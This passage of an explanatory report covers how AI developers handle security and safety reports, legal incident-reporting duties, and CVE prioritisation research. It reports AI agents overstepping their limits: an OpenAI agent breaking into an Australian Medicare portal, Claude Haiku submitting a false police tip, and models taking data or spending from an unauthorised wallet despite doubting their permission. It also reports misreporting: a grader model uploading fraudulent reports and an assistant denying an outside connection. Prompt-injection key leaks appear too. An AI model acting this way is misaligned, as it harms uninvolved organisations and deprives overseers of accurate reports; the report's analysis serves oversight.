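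According to the same policy, a person has generally reviewed every report, but 63% of those on the dashboard were sent without being checked by the outside firms. Anthropic's staff may have reviewed some of them, and some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

Several kinds of flaw fall outside the new limits:

- For software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, Anthropic will agree on a timetable with the vendor.
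- It will do the same for flaws that require a change to a technical specification. A design problem like the one OX Security reported in MCP might qualify, if Anthropic found it in someone else's standard.
- The limits do not cover AI findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to them.

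Anthropic has not always kept to its existing deadline. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that were more than 90 days old and still undisclosed. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were overdue for disclosure and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension may have been kind to the maintainers, but it makes it harder to predict how strictly Anthropic will apply a 30-day limit.

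### Flaws reported to Anthropic

Anthropic sets no such deadline for flaws in its own products, but the dates that researchers have published allow a rough comparison.

Anthropic took four days to fix the first flaw that RyotaK reported, well within the new limit, but was still working on the related problem with copied settings more than ten weeks after the report. Under a 30-day rule, users would have learned by the end of November 2025, instead of the following April, about the critical flaw that Guan reported.

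These are a few cases that researchers chose to write about, so they do not show Anthropic's usual speed. But the company can meet a short deadline more easily than most of the maintainers it sends reports to. It employs engineers and has strong models, and many Claude Code users receive updates automatically.

Anthropic is also stricter about the reports it receives than about some of those it sends. Its bounty rules let it close false or theoretical reports from AI models and automated scanners as "Not Applicable", and they require reporters to validate every flaw and supply a working demonstration. It is fair to ask this of people who want payment, and maintainers who have not asked for unreviewed findings could reasonably ask the same of Anthropic.

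## Reports of harmful agent behaviour at OpenAI and Anthropic

Safety reports often can't include the working demonstration that developers can reasonably ask for in security reports. If an assistant deletes the wrong photographs, its user may be unable to reproduce the error, and there is no attacker whose method the user could copy. The policies that Piao and colleagues read also excluded jailbreaks and harmful output more often than they accepted them. OpenAI has since opened a bounty for harmful behaviour by its products, but it still excludes jailbreaks.

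### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI launched the programme on 25 March for problems that could cause real abuse or harm but do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). It runs on Bugcrowd under the rules of the company's security bounty, with some additions. According to SecurityWeek, it covers agent products such as Codex and the Atlas browser, as well as the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services.

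OpenAI lists these kinds of agent behaviour as eligible:

- An attacker's text reliably takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack has to work at least 50% of the time.
- An OpenAI agent does something forbidden on OpenAI's own website, at scale.
- An OpenAI agent does something else that could be harmful. The report has to show plausible and material harm.

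The deleted photographs would come under the last of these, which requires no attacker and has no stated success rate. The user would still have to persuade an analyst that the loss was material. SecurityWeek reports that the top reward of $7,500 is for severe problems that are "consistently reproducible", so a report of a rare fault may earn a smaller reward even if the fault causes greater damage.

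The first item on the list is prompt injection, which many people would call a security problem. If Mara had found her key leak in Codex, it would fit the description exactly, and her report could belong in a programme that pays at most $7,500 instead of one that pays up to $100,000. The classification could also affect what customers learn, because OpenAI's policy on assigning CVEs covers technical flaws that threaten the confidentiality of data but excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities" such as jailbreaks and policy bypasses. Mara should therefore make clear that the leak exposes private data, whichever form she fills in.

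A report submitted through the wrong form can still reach the right team. Staff from both programmes triage submissions and may move a report from one programme to the other, depending on its scope and which team owns the problem. This arrangement is sensible for a report like Mara's, though it leaves OpenAI to decide which scale of rewards applies.

The 50% rule is harder to defend, because an attacker who reaches many users does not need every attempt to work. OpenAI also does not specify the number of attempts, so chance can decide whether a report qualifies. If an attack works 60% of the time, about one in six tests of ten attempts will have fewer than five successes.

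Besides jailbreaks, OpenAI excludes ways around its content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety, such as getting a model to be rude or to repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. It occasionally runs private campaigns to find particular harms, including biological ones. It may also pay for a flaw outside its categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix.

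That last provision could matter when an agent makes false statements. If Mara's assistant denies having made any outside connection, its user has no reason to replace the stolen key, so the false statement prolongs the harm. A reporter who explained this effect would have a much better case than one who reported only the lie. No confirmed figures are available yet for how many such reports OpenAI has accepted or paid for.

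### Anthropic's separate address for model behaviour

Anthropic has no equivalent public bounty. It takes reports about model behaviour at a model safety email address and reports about software flaws through HackerOne. It has offered rewards for jailbreaks through separate programmes.

The division works when the reporter can tell whether the model or the software around it caused the problem. With an agent tool, this is often unclear. If Claude Code deletes a folder, the model may have misread the request, or the software may have failed to ask for permission. Either way, the user sees only that the folder is gone. The report about Claude Code's deny rules similarly did not fit clearly into either channel.

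Many users will file the problem on Claude Code's public tracker instead, where the labelling model may mark a complaint about Claude's honesty as invalid. Anthropic could reduce the confusion by having the staff of both channels share one queue, as OpenAI does. Users would then only need to describe what happened.

Both companies' channels are also set up for complaints from people who use the product. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 harmed or inconvenienced organisations that had never chosen to use the agent involved.

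### The Medicare portal: 83 days to an email

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

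| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security team finds the email in a daily check |
| 14 September | The team begins to test whether the reported flaw is real |
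| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have been told |

The agency had not noticed the breach. OpenAI found it by searching back through what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs, which explains much of the delay before August. It is harder to explain why OpenAI then took at least 29 days to email the agency, because it did not need to finish its investigation before reporting the server intrusion.

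OpenAI sent the email to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". The email also disclosed what OpenAI's model had done, said the company had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and offered a briefing. Services Australia's staff handled it like any other outside report and started by checking that the flaw existed. The address was a poor choice for disclosing a breach, because messages sent there join a queue of claims that may be false. A telephone call to the agency's head of security would probably have reached senior officials sooner.

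OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws in other organisations' software. It lists circumstances that can justify disclosure, including credible evidence that someone is exploiting the flaw and a vendor's failure to respond. A procedure like this suits a researcher who has found a flaw, but Services Australia also needed to know that someone had already used one to get in, what they had taken and whether they could get in again.

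The agency caused some of the later delay. The email sat for almost 36 hours until the daily check, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. When the government made the breach public, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

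### The false tip in Philadelphia

The second incident did far less damage, but news of it took almost as long to reach the people concerned. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

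The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the records of their unsolved murder website, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to 7 October. The police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, but going by the dates, the delay was 81 days, closer to three months.

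Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published a report on this and similar cases, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report describes a model submitting a sensitive form when it should not have, and cases in which Claude ran commands on a server or worked around a restriction. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

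"Minimal" is a fair description of the result, but partly because a spam filter stopped the false tip. If the tip had reached detectives, it could have wasted their time or led them to question someone innocent. When a model causes harm by accident, the outcome of one incident is a poor guide to how bad the next could be. Security teams already rate a flaw by what an attacker could do with it, even if nobody has yet done so. A triage team could likewise rate unintended actions by the harm they could cause.

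Both companies responded by changing how they test models. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations and said that it was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely. OpenAI also blocked internet access during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all of that activity. Cutting off internet access effectively protects other people's websites from models under test, but released agents need the internet for much of their work, so for those agents the companies have to rely on training, monitoring and limits on what the agents can do.

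### Finding incidents that nobody reported

The developers found both incidents in their own records, not through outside complaints, so no system for ranking reports could have helped. Relying on internal records has its own gaps.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such search in detail. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. In August, staff gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group, found transcripts that the scan had missed. These contained a fourth case, from January.

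Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four cases and no others as severe. The result is reassuring, but it depends on the initial scan catching the right transcripts and on Claude recognising misconduct by other copies of Claude.

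Because a search like this does not depend on popularity, it can find an incident that harmed one person as easily as one that harmed thousands, provided the developer knows what to look for. But this search covered the company's own tests. A developer has less freedom to read its customers' sessions, and its records may not include everything an agent does on a customer's computer. User reports therefore remain important for released tools.

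Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune on 7 September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI had confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the swarm for weeks.

### OpenAI's 19 published cases

Nine days after Nolan's article, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports on behaviour it had seen in the previous six months. Misalignment here means that a model ignores its instructions or takes actions that its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally.

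By 16 October, the company's disclosure page listed 19 cases, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported. The earliest was from January and the latest from 6 October, but most were from May or June. The four newest additions all took place in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. It rated two of the four "critical":

- A model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission.
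- A model that was looking up public data also accessed and changed an organisation's internal systems.

In another of the four, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Both this model and the one that took the hospital data went ahead even though their written reasoning included doubts about whether they had permission.

OpenAI selects which cases to publish under a voluntary framework, so the 19 published cases are not a full count of what went wrong. The cluster of cases in May and June is weak evidence that its agents behaved worst in those months, because it may partly reflect which runs the company reviewed most closely, and the later ban on internet access would have prevented many similar incidents.

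The cases show why a safety report can need a different remedy from a security report. In the hospital case, a second AI model graded the first one's work and marked some of the responses from the unauthorised download as correct. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, argued in September that a grading program that fails to notice cheating rewards it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. The website's owner could fix the flaw in its access controls, but the model's tendency to look for such flaws would remain until OpenAI changed its grading. OpenAI says it has since improved the grading. The incident of 6 October suggests that this work is unfinished, because the model that misbehaved was a grader, which tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found.

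A conventional advisory would leave out much of what users need to know about harmful agent behaviour. Developers can use one to tell users to replace version 1 with version 2, but a change in training may only make the behaviour rarer. A useful notice would have to indicate roughly how often the behaviour occurred before and after the change.

### When the law requires a report

OpenAI's page is voluntary, but three laws now require some developers to report certain incidents to the authorities.

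| Law | What must be reported | Deadline | Recipient | Applies since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | A flaw in a product that attackers are already exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report later | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 11 September 2026 |
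| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |

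The Cyber Resilience Act has the shortest deadlines but covers only security. It applies to hardware and software products sold in the EU, which would normally include a coding assistant installed on a customer's computer. Mara's demonstration would not trigger a report, because it shows only that an attack is possible. If she also supplied reliable evidence that someone had been stealing keys this way, the vendor would have 24 hours to send its first warning. It would also have to tell affected users, which would make it much harder to fix a flaw silently. The Act does not cover an assistant that deletes photographs by mistake unless the product's security is involved.

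The AI Act comes closer to covering safety reports. Its definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act sets no deadline in days for general-purpose models, but the EU's code of practice does. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI has signed the code in full. Once signatories become aware of an incident, they have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

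SB 53 has the highest threshold. A critical safety incident must fit one of these descriptions:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

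OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its duties in California and the EU, defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Its examples of loss of control over a model include autonomous conduct that would be theft if a person did it. The payment from the cryptocurrency wallet resembles that conduct, but the harm was far below the framework's threshold.

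These thresholds would exclude many of the incidents described above. The false tip in Philadelphia hurt nobody. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty had not begun when the Medicare agent got into the Australian agency's server, and the flaw was in that server, not in an OpenAI product. It is less clear whether the European code covers a breach in Australia. If its five-day limit had applied, and OpenAI knew of the breach by 12 August, the report would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before the company emailed Services Australia.

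Even that report would have gone to officials in Europe. None of the three laws gives website owners a general right to be told that an agent has entered or misled their site, although other laws, such as those on personal data, may do so in some cases. The Next Web adds that reports under the code are not public, and that a disused wiki full of agents' posts does not fit neatly into any of the code's categories. OpenAI is therefore partly right that developers lack a clear standard for misalignment that causes no measurable harm. That is a weaker excuse for delay in the case of the Medicare breach, which involved an intrusion and an obvious victim.

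### Can a user's report start the clock?

A user's report can lead to a legal reporting duty, but the deadline does not necessarily start on the day the user sends it. OpenAI's governance framework lists support tickets and external reporting forms among the ways the company may detect a safety incident, alongside automated monitoring, staff and the press. Staff then assess whether the event counts as an incident, rate its severity, investigate it and check whether any law requires a report.

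The framework does not specify at which of these steps OpenAI considers itself aware. Suppose a user sends a ticket on day 0, an employee reads it on day 10 and investigators confirm a serious incident on day 20. A 15-day deadline would expire on day 25 if it ran from the reading of the ticket, and on day 35 if it ran from the confirmation. It is reasonable for developers to do some checking before they report, since authorities do not want thousands of unfounded claims, but a deadline that starts only after triage gives developers little reason to triage quickly.

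Automated triage makes it harder to settle whether a company knew about a reported problem. On Claude Code's tracker, an AI model reads every new issue, and a script may close the issue before any employee has seen it. A regulator could argue that a company knows what its systems have read, and the company could reply that knowledge requires a person who understood the report. Developers could avoid the dispute by having a person look at every report of death, injury, intrusion or large financial loss, regardless of its votes or activity.

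California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. Someone whose report a developer has closed or ignored can therefore report the problem to the state, but few complaints about agent tools will be serious enough to qualify.

### A shared system for reporting AI flaws

These laws will still not cover most safety reports, which each developer handles in its own way. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a common system modelled on how the software industry handles security flaws. In the paper, "flaw" includes harmful behaviour as well as security problems.

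Under the proposal, researchers would follow agreed rules for responsible testing and fill in a standard form that identifies the system and version, describes the flaw and names the policy it violates. Developers would open disclosure programmes with a broad scope and promise not to take legal action against people who tested their systems in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone affected, because a flaw in one company's model often appears in others.

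Reporters give severity and prevalence separately on the form. This would help with severe problems that few people notice, because a triage team could see that a fault was rare but destructive, which a single score or vote count could hide. If a leak like Mara's affected 50 assistants, the person reporting it could send the centre one report instead of 50.

One objection is that wider sharing makes leaks more likely, and a leaked technique that defeats the safeguards of every major model would be dangerous. The centre could send full details only to developers who need them for a fix, but it would have to decide quickly which developers those were.

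Companies may also worry that a promise not to sue would protect people who misuse their models and call it research. The proposed rules of conduct partly address this, because anyone who stole data or harmed other users would lose the protection. Some cases would still be borderline, such as when a researcher has to read a stranger's file to prove that an agent could leak it.

The volume of machine-written reports has become a bigger problem since Longpre and colleagues wrote. An AI model can easily fill in a standard form, and if a false report takes an hour to check and a centre forwards it to 20 developers, they waste 20 hours in total. The centre could avoid this by checking reports itself first, but it would need skilled staff and money to pay them. Developers would also have to trust its judgement enough not to repeat the check.

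The proposal also depends on someone outside the company noticing the flaw. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police did not know anything had happened, so they could not have filled in the form. For incidents in a developer's own tests, requiring the developer to notify the affected organisation within a few days of discovery would help more. Under such a rule, Services Australia would have received its warning in August.

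## How the CVE system ranks flaws, and what attention predicts

The CVE list has been the software industry's shared public record of security flaws since 1999, and by February 2026 it held about 315,000 published entries. Researchers have compared many of these entries with evidence of real attacks. Their comparisons cover all kinds of software, not just agent tools, but they are the best available test of whether the flaws that get public attention are the ones attackers use.

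### Who can assign a CVE

*GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) counts 506 CVE numbering authorities as of February 2026, including vendors, open-source projects and national response teams. An authority reserves an identifier when it learns of a flaw. It publishes the entry after confirming the flaw and filling in details such as the affected products and the fixed version. It can also reject an entry, for example as a duplicate.

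Vendors can misuse the power to reject CVEs. After outside researchers had analysed one flaw, the company that made the affected product signed up as a CVE numbering authority and rejected the CVE. The identifier dates from 2022, but the entry was not listed as published until 1 September 2025.

A published CVE does not prove that a flaw exists. In a survey that Akhoundali and colleagues cite, 54% of participants wrongly believed that only verified flaws receive one. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that 54 were fakes generated by AI. The fakes still reached the US National Vulnerability Database, and one entry in the batch had a score of 10. In September, CISA proposed a framework for better CVE data, according to *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global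 CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026).

### What the US database processes first

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, adds information to published CVEs, such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Security teams rely on these details to check whether they use the vulnerable software and decide how urgently to update it.

NIST used to try to process every CVE, but it has been falling behind since early 2024. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. The number of new CVEs in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026). At its 2025 rate, NIST would process about two-fifths of them in a full year.

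Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to three groups, which ITPro lists:

- Flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which NIST aims to process within one business day.
- Flaws in software that the federal government uses.
- Flaws in software that a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity classes as critical.

The NVD still lists all other CVEs, but NIST does not schedule them for processing. Anyone can email NIST to request an exception.

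NIST's announcement gave no figure for the backlog, but Akhoundali and colleagues counted 28,394 CVEs awaiting analysis in February, plus 975 under review. NIST moved unprocessed entries from before 1 March into the "Not Scheduled" category, so most of the backlog left the queue unanalysed. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said of the growing volume that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

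The three criteria do not include severity, so a moderate flaw in a program that federal agencies use comes before a critical flaw in an agent tool that only a few startups have installed. This is reasonable for a national database, because a flaw in widely used software can harm more people. But NIST acknowledges that the criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and new agent tools seem particularly likely to fall outside them.

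NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one. Scores from other organisations were already common. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) examined 38,368 CVEs from 2025 as they stood 30 days after publication. The NVD had scored 20% of them, another 63% had scores only from other organisations, and the rest had no usable score. Numbering authorities are often vendors, so a vendor's rating of a flaw in its own product may now be the only one available.

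### Four ways to rank a flaw

CVSS rates a flaw's severity from the answers to fixed questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password and what the attacker could read or change. The base score, which most people use, does not rise when attacks begin.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of security response teams, publishes a new score for every CVE each day. The model learns from past attacks, using inputs such as the vendor, published exploit code and mentions online. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that EPSS does not estimate the damage or account for an organisation's own protections.

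CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) lists flaws with credible evidence of real attacks. US civilian agencies must fix them by a set date. The catalogue held only 1,513 CVEs in February 2026, and it does not rank them. Staff update it by hand, usually on working days.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the decision tree from CERT/CC, leads to an action, from "defer" to "immediate", instead of a score. CISA publishes answers to three of the questions for many CVEs:

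- Is there no known exploit, a public demonstration or an active attack?
- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

The remaining questions depend on who is deciding. According to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), a company that runs the software considers its own exposure and the effect on its business, while a vendor deciding when to issue a patch considers the effect on its customers.

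The four methods can put the same flaws in very different orders. Suppose a company uses a coding assistant with three publicly known flaws:

- **Key leak:** This is Mara's flaw, in which text in a project file makes the assistant send out an access key. Attackers have used it against a few companies.
- **Open dashboard:** Anyone who can reach the assistant's control page can run commands on its server. The company's page is on the public internet, but nobody is known to have an exploit.
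- **File reader:** An optional web page lets outsiders read files. Exploit code is popular online, but this company has turned the page off.

The scores below are invented but plausible, with each flaw's rank in brackets.

| Method | Key leak | Open dashboard | File reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 6.5 (3rd) | 9.8 (1st) | 7.5 (2nd) |
| EPSS | 2% (2nd) | 1% (3rd) | 60% (1st) |
| KEV | Listed (1st) | Not listed (tied) | Not listed (tied) |
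| SSVC, at this company | Out-of-cycle (1st) | Scheduled (2nd) | Defer (3rd) |

CVSS ranks the key leak last because the user has to open the project and the attack directly exposes data without changing anything. The score does not account for what the thief could do with the key. EPSS ranks the file reader first because attackers are likely to try popular exploit code, even though they could not use it against this company.

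SSVC gives the most sensible order here, but someone has to know that the dashboard is exposed and that the file reader is turned off. Another company, with the file reader on and the dashboard not exposed, might need to fix the file reader first.

A developer with a new private report has to rely on CVSS, SSVC or a scheme of its own, such as the severity tables made for AI, because EPSS covers only published CVEs and KEV requires evidence of attacks.

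Scores can also change quickly after publication. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a CVE from 19 December 2025 whose EPSS score rose from 3.5% after a week to 63.8% after 30 days. Over the same period, the CVSS score they used fell from 9.9 to 8.8 because the NVD added its own rating. In March, CISA listed the flaw as exploited.

### Coverage and efficiency

Researchers usually judge a ranking rule by two measures:

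Coverage = exploited flaws selected ÷ all exploited flaws

Efficiency = exploited flaws selected ÷ all flaws selected

Suppose attackers exploit 50 of 1,000 flaws, and a rule selects 100 flaws, including 20 of the exploited ones. The rule's coverage is 40% (20 of 50) and its efficiency is 20% (20 of 100). Selecting all 1,000 would raise coverage to 100% but cut efficiency to 5%. Neither measure accounts for damage, so a rule can score well on both and still miss the flaw used in the most destructive attack.

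The table compares published results. "Selected" is the share of all CVEs in the sample that someone following the rule would have to fix or investigate.

| Sample | Rule | Selected | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192,035 CVEs, December 2022 | CVSS 9.1 or above | About 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| | EPSS version 3, same number of CVEs | About 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| | KEV | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
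| About 239,000 CVEs, 2025 | CVSS 7 or above | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| | EPSS version 4, similar coverage | 6% | About 75% | 47% |
| 38,368 new CVEs, March–December 2025 | Top 5% by CVSS | 5% | 12.5% | 0.26% |
| | Top 5% by EPSS | 5% | 40.0% | 0.83% |
| 15,141 new CVEs, January–March 2026 | Top 5% by CVSS | 5% | 36.4% | 0.53% |
| | Top 5% by EPSS | 5% | 27.3% | 0.40% |

The 2022 figures come from *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), and the first set of 2025 figures comes from Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. Both groups helped build EPSS, so they had an interest in it performing well. They found that a team using EPSS could catch as many exploited flaws as one using a CVSS threshold of 7, with about an eighth of the work. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) had already reported that CVSS scores of 9 or above covered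 only 25.0% of exploited flaws.

Jacobs and colleagues counted only attacks that their partners' sensors recorded in the following 30 days, and attackers did not use every flaw listed in KEV in that time. KEV's efficiency may therefore seem low for a list of flaws that attackers have used.

The last four rows come from a harder test by Martinuz and Ceravolo. They ranked only new flaws, 30 days after publication, and left out any already in KEV. They then counted how many CISA added to KEV over the next 180 days. CISA added only 40 from the 2025 sample and 11 from the 2026 sample, so even a perfect rule would have had low efficiency.

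EPSS caught 16 of the 40 exploited flaws in 2025, and CVSS caught five. In early 2026, CVSS caught four of the 11 and EPSS caught three, but 11 flaws are too few to show which method is better. In both periods, more than half of the exploited flaws were on neither list.

In the study's 2025 sample, 3,743 flaws tied at a CVSS score of 9.8, but only 1,678 of them could be selected. Martinuz and Ceravolo selected the oldest first. Depending on how they broke the tie, the CVSS selection could have included three to nine of the 40 exploited flaws, still far fewer than the EPSS selection. In the 2026 sample, the range was one to five, so a different way of breaking ties could have put CVSS behind EPSS.

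A developer with hundreds of "critical" reports has the same problem. The score cannot determine which to handle first, so the order may depend on when the reports arrived or who complains most. Deliberately choosing a second criterion, such as the number of users exposed, would be better.

FIRST began publishing scores from a fifth version of EPSS in June 2026, after the period covered by these tests. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a 23% improvement by the company's own measure.

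### What tweets predicted in 2014

EPSS combines some signs of public attention with hundreds of other inputs. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media* (Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras, 2015) studied attention more directly, using tweets that mentioned CVEs between February 2014 and January 2015. Its main sample contained 5,865 flaws, and it found evidence of real attacks on 77 of them (1.3%).

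The median flaw received 14 tweets. Only 24 flaws had more than 1,000, and attackers had exploited 11 of them. These 24 were about 35 times as likely to have been exploited as the average flaw. But the other 66 exploited flaws had 1,000 tweets or fewer, and close to half of all exploited flaws had fewer than 50.

These figures call for caution because the tweet counts cover the whole period, so some people were probably reacting to attacks that had already begun. The evidence of attacks also came from the security company Symantec, which covered Microsoft and Adobe products well but had no product for Linux. One widely discussed Linux flaw therefore counted as unexploited, although attackers were using it against Android phones.

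Sabottke and colleagues then trained a program to identify exploited flaws from the words in the tweets, information about the accounts and data from vulnerability databases. A CVSS threshold alone was never more than 9% efficient. For Microsoft and Adobe products, the program could be about ten times as efficient as CVSS, but only by missing more exploited flaws.

Using only the most informative fifth of users gave similar efficiency to using a larger group. These users included researchers and computer repairers who posted about viruses found in their shops. This suggests that a triage team can learn more from a few well-informed reporters than from many votes.

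*Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (Bullough, Yanchenko and colleagues, 2017) argued that the test overstated the program's performance. Sabottke and colleagues had divided their data at random, so the program could learn from later flaws before predicting earlier ones. They had acknowledged this and said that one year of data was too little to divide by date. Bullough and colleagues also objected that nobody had checked whether tweets were more useful than the official description of each flaw. These criticisms weaken the case for the program but do not affect the simple tweet counts.

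A later study, *Analyzing the Perceived Severity of Cybersecurity Threats Reported on Social Media* (2019), found that the wording of tweets could give early warning of real attacks. It also noted that anyone with enough fake accounts can manipulate a method that relies on message volume. Someone with enough fake accounts can also manipulate votes on an issue tracker.

### Named flaws and press coverage

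Researchers sometimes give a flaw a memorable name, which helps it attract attention. The best-known example in the 2014 data is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. It received more than 25,000 tweets, and the attention was justified in this case because the first detected exploits appeared 21 hours after its disclosure.

But one famous case is not enough to tell whether named flaws are generally more dangerous. Sabottke and colleagues found that many people who discussed Heartbleed and similar flaws had no useful information about exploits. The researchers removed keywords for such flaws from their program because the words would soon be out of date.

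Press coverage may help to predict attacks, but the evidence on how much is also thin. In the data that Jacobs and colleagues used, only 124 CVEs had a reference labelled as press or media coverage. Version 4 of EPSS added mentions from hundreds of websites, but Empirical Security's announcement does not separate their effect from that of the other changes.

### Stars on exploit code

Akhoundali and colleagues measured a different kind of attention, based on GitHub activity involving code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. For each CVE, they counted the people who had published, starred (bookmarked) or forked (copied) such code. They compared the results with 4,610 flaws known to be exploited, which came mainly from KEV and a larger list kept by VulnCheck.

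They found that a threshold of 12 people best balanced coverage and efficiency. The table compares their counts with those for flaws heavily discussed on Twitter. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| | More than 1,000 tweets, 2014 | At least 12 people on GitHub, up to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws above the threshold | 24 | 2,012 |
| Exploited flaws among them | 11 | 873 |
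| Efficiency | 46% | 43% |
| All known exploited flaws | 77 | 4,610 |
| Coverage | 14% | 19% |

The two studies used different signals and lists of attacks, but their results were very similar. Nearly half of the flaws that attracted a lot of attention were exploited, but more than four-fifths of exploited flaws attracted less than that.

In the GitHub data, 43% of the flaws above the attention threshold were known to be exploited, compared with about 1.2% of those below it. But there were about 155 times as many flaws below the threshold, so most of the known exploited flaws were in that group.

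Lowering the threshold to a single person publishing exploit code raises coverage to only 30% and reduces efficiency to 18%. The researchers found no code on GitHub that they could match to the other 70% of known exploited flaws.

Attention was also weakly related to severity. Among flaws published since 2018, 7.5% of those with a CVSS score of 9 or above had exploit code on GitHub, compared with 1.4% of those below 4. The severe flaws were about five times as likely to have exploit code there, but more than 90% of them had none.

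Akhoundali and colleagues argue that GitHub attention predicts attacks rather than just following them. For 412 flaws, they compared the busiest 30 days before CISA added the flaw to KEV with the busiest 30 days afterwards. The earlier period averaged 176 interactions and the later one 14.

This shows that attention often comes before a KEV listing, but not that it comes before the first attack, because CISA may list a flaw long after attackers start using it. The researchers also included only flaws that had received some attention in the 30 days before the listing, which makes it more likely that attention would peak before the listing.

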